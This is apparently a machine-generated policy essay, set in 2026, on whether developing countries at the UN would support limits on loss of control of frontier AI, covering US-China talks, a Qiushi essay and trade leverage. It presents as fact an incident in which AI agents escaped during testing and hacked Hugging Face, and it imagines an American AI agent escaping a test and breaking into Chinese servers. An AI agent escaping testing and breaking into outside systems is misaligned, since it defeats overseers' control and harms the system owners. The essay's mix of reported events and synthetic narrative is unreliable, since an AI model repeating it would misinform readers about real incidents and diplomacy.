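Abungu's *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* addresses this message to the governments concerned. *Qiushi* also stressed that AI risks spread quickly across borders and that no country can manage them alone. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, 2025) presents recommendations by contributors from eight developing countries, including AI safety institutes in the South, which would give governments staff who could judge the danger for themselves.

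A government with an interest in limits may still not work for them, because a treaty that made laboratories safer would benefit every country, including those that did nothing to bring it about. A small mission has more reason to pursue a training grant that only its own country would receive. Exposed countries may also care more about other limits. The Global South Alliance asked the July Dialogue for agreed "AI red lines", but defined them by risks to human rights, democracy and the well-being of society. Loss of control could fit that definition, though it isn't an obvious priority.

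Governments may also come to believe that advanced AI is their way out of poverty. Abungu and colleagues use climate policy as a warning. Many developing countries are badly exposed to climate change, yet some, including India, argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth, and this argument strongly influenced the negotiations. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if the same countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. Nigeria's speech to the Assembly in September suggests that some governments already believe this.

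The comparison is limited because climate rules would have restricted those countries' own power stations. Limits on frontier AI, like the nuclear ban, would leave most developing countries unrestricted and apply to others. Exposure to the risk is a decent reason to expect a yes vote, which takes little effort, but a weaker reason to expect any country to spend two years sponsoring and defending the clause.

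It also makes linkage harder to judge. Suppose the developing state in the example secretly values the controls at +1 instead of −2. It would vote for them without getting anything in return, but it could pretend to object, hold out for the whole package and gain 6. The G77 may be silent on loss of control because its governments don't care about it or because they are waiting for an offer. There is no evidence that any of them is bluffing, but a sponsor couldn't easily tell if one were.

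### Irrelevance

Only a few countries host the companies that build the most advanced AI, and only those countries can regulate the companies directly. They don't need the UN's permission and can ignore its recommendations. On this view, the G77's votes affect little beyond what the UN says about AI.

GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* argues against limiting talks to a few countries, but first gives a fair account of the reasons for doing so. Small, similar groups can agree faster, and if a few countries produce most cutting-edge AI, coordination among them could remove most of the global risk. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures that Tanner and colleagues take from the UN's scientific panel. Participants in their forum doubted that the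 General Assembly would produce much of substance unless those two countries cooperated on specific problems.

So far, American and Chinese leaders have agreed on little that would restrain AI laboratories. In November 2024 they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) presents as a sign of shared interest in hard safety limits. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. That month, according to Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The protocol would address people misusing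 AI, which is a separate problem from loss of control.

The September summit in Washington produced more. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes these terms from a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both measures. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into Chinese servers, for example, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the breach wasn't a deliberate attack.

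The White House also announced that both countries would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though Xinhua kept writing "AI". The Korea Times reports that Trump wants the change because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. That probably also explains why the US tried to change the wording of the ITU's AI resolution, which makes the proposal even weaker evidence that Washington is worried about superintelligence.

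In Shenzhen in November, Xi called on the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

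*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, and jacquesthibs found little further detail in China's short record of the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls also remains unresolved.

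On the five-step scale, the dialogue is at or just below the first step, because it covers "risks" without naming loss of control. The incident channel is useful but neither an assessment nor a standard. Keeping humans in military decisions could count as a fourth-step prohibition if the two governments wrote it down, though it would not cover civilian laboratories. The irrelevance argument is right that the United States and China hold the power to limit frontier AI, but they have hardly used it together, so their talks are not yet a working alternative to the UN.

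### The *Qiushi* essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published the strongest sign so far that China might want more, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in AI's abilities, systems might develop unexpected goals that could threaten human survival. This describes both misalignment and loss of control, and few governments have described these risks so plainly at the UN.

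jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing AI down. But Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks by September, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

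The essay also called for safety red lines, risk warnings and emergency response systems. It attacked "small circles" that bypass the UN and ignore developing countries' demands, and it named the UN and China's own World AI Cooperation Organisation as suitable forums. This position makes it awkward for Beijing to settle limits with Washington alone, and gives China a reason to bring any agreement to a body where developing countries have most of the votes.

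### Taking a small agreement to the UN

The United States and China could handle AI as Washington and Moscow handled nuclear non-proliferation in 1968. They would first agree on tests and limits for their own laboratories, then invite other countries to join and offer them something in return.

Other countries could make such an agreement more effective as well as more respectable. Abungu and colleagues list several ways developing countries could affect dangerous AI. Companies might train models in data centres there, hire local workers to rate a model's answers during training, or release powerful models that local programmers could then modify. The last already looks realistic, because many strong open-weight models are available. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments require developers who modify the most advanced models to assess the risks, and to get official approval before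 release if the assessment shows severe risk. An American-Chinese treaty couldn't impose such rules on India or Singapore. GovAI likewise warns rich countries not to underestimate the value of including the South as AI capabilities spread.

Podar argues that including developing countries makes international agreements more legitimate. In practice, legitimacy might mean that a customs office enforces the rules more carefully because its country helped write them. Camelli and de Mooij take the argument furthest, saying that rules written by clubs would reflect the power of a few countries and companies, and that only the UN can deal with sovereignty, fairness and safety in one place. They accept that smaller groups move faster on technical standards.

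Other countries can also apply pressure as customers. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, calls this demand-side governance. A country that imports AI can require safety certificates, risk assessments or insurance before anyone sells or uses a system there. The group thinks Brazil, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea have particular leverage, and wants them to coordinate. It also proposes a global compact limited to extreme risks, so that governments wouldn't have to settle every other dispute about AI first.

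Buyers' leverage is limited because a system can escape control before anybody sells it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July got out during testing, when import rules would not yet have applied. Buyers could partly address this by demanding proof of how a company tests all its models, including unreleased ones. But a small market would have trouble enforcing that demand, and buyers' leverage would not work well for open-weight models, which people can download without a contract.

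Suppliers may have more leverage than buyers. In its submission to the Dialogue, CFG points out that TSMC makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, that ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns, and that Nvidia controls most of the market for AI processors. CFG argues that rules on how people use AI can't govern these companies' decisions. A UN majority would also have difficulty influencing those decisions, because ASML is Dutch, Nvidia is American, and TSMC is based in Taiwan, which isn't a UN member.

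Another option is to start without the great powers. According to the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, speakers at a side event to the July Dialogue cited the ban on landmines as an example of what small and medium-sized states can achieve with campaign groups. The United States, China and Russia have never joined that treaty, but it still removed many mines because dozens of other countries had mines to give up. Brazil and South Africa have no comparable stock of frontier AI. Their coalition could draft a text and make refusal embarrassing, but it could do little directly about the laboratories building frontier AI.

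Rival clubs are recruiting members of the G77. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organisation in July, though participants in their forum noted that no Western countries and few African ones took part. Five of the ten partners that joined Pax Silica in June belong to the G77: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. If a clause on loss of control came from only one club, members of the other might oppose it out of loyalty or to protect their access to technology.

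A joint American-Chinese draft would avoid that problem. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) says such cooperation is possible, though it quotes Trump as saying that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". One speaker at the forum described by Tanner and colleagues saw a modest role for the UN, like that of an orchestra conductor, in coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new ones. That role would suit a bilateral agreement quite well if its sponsors consulted the G77 before finishing the text, and so avoided the mass abstentions that Russia's draft met in November.
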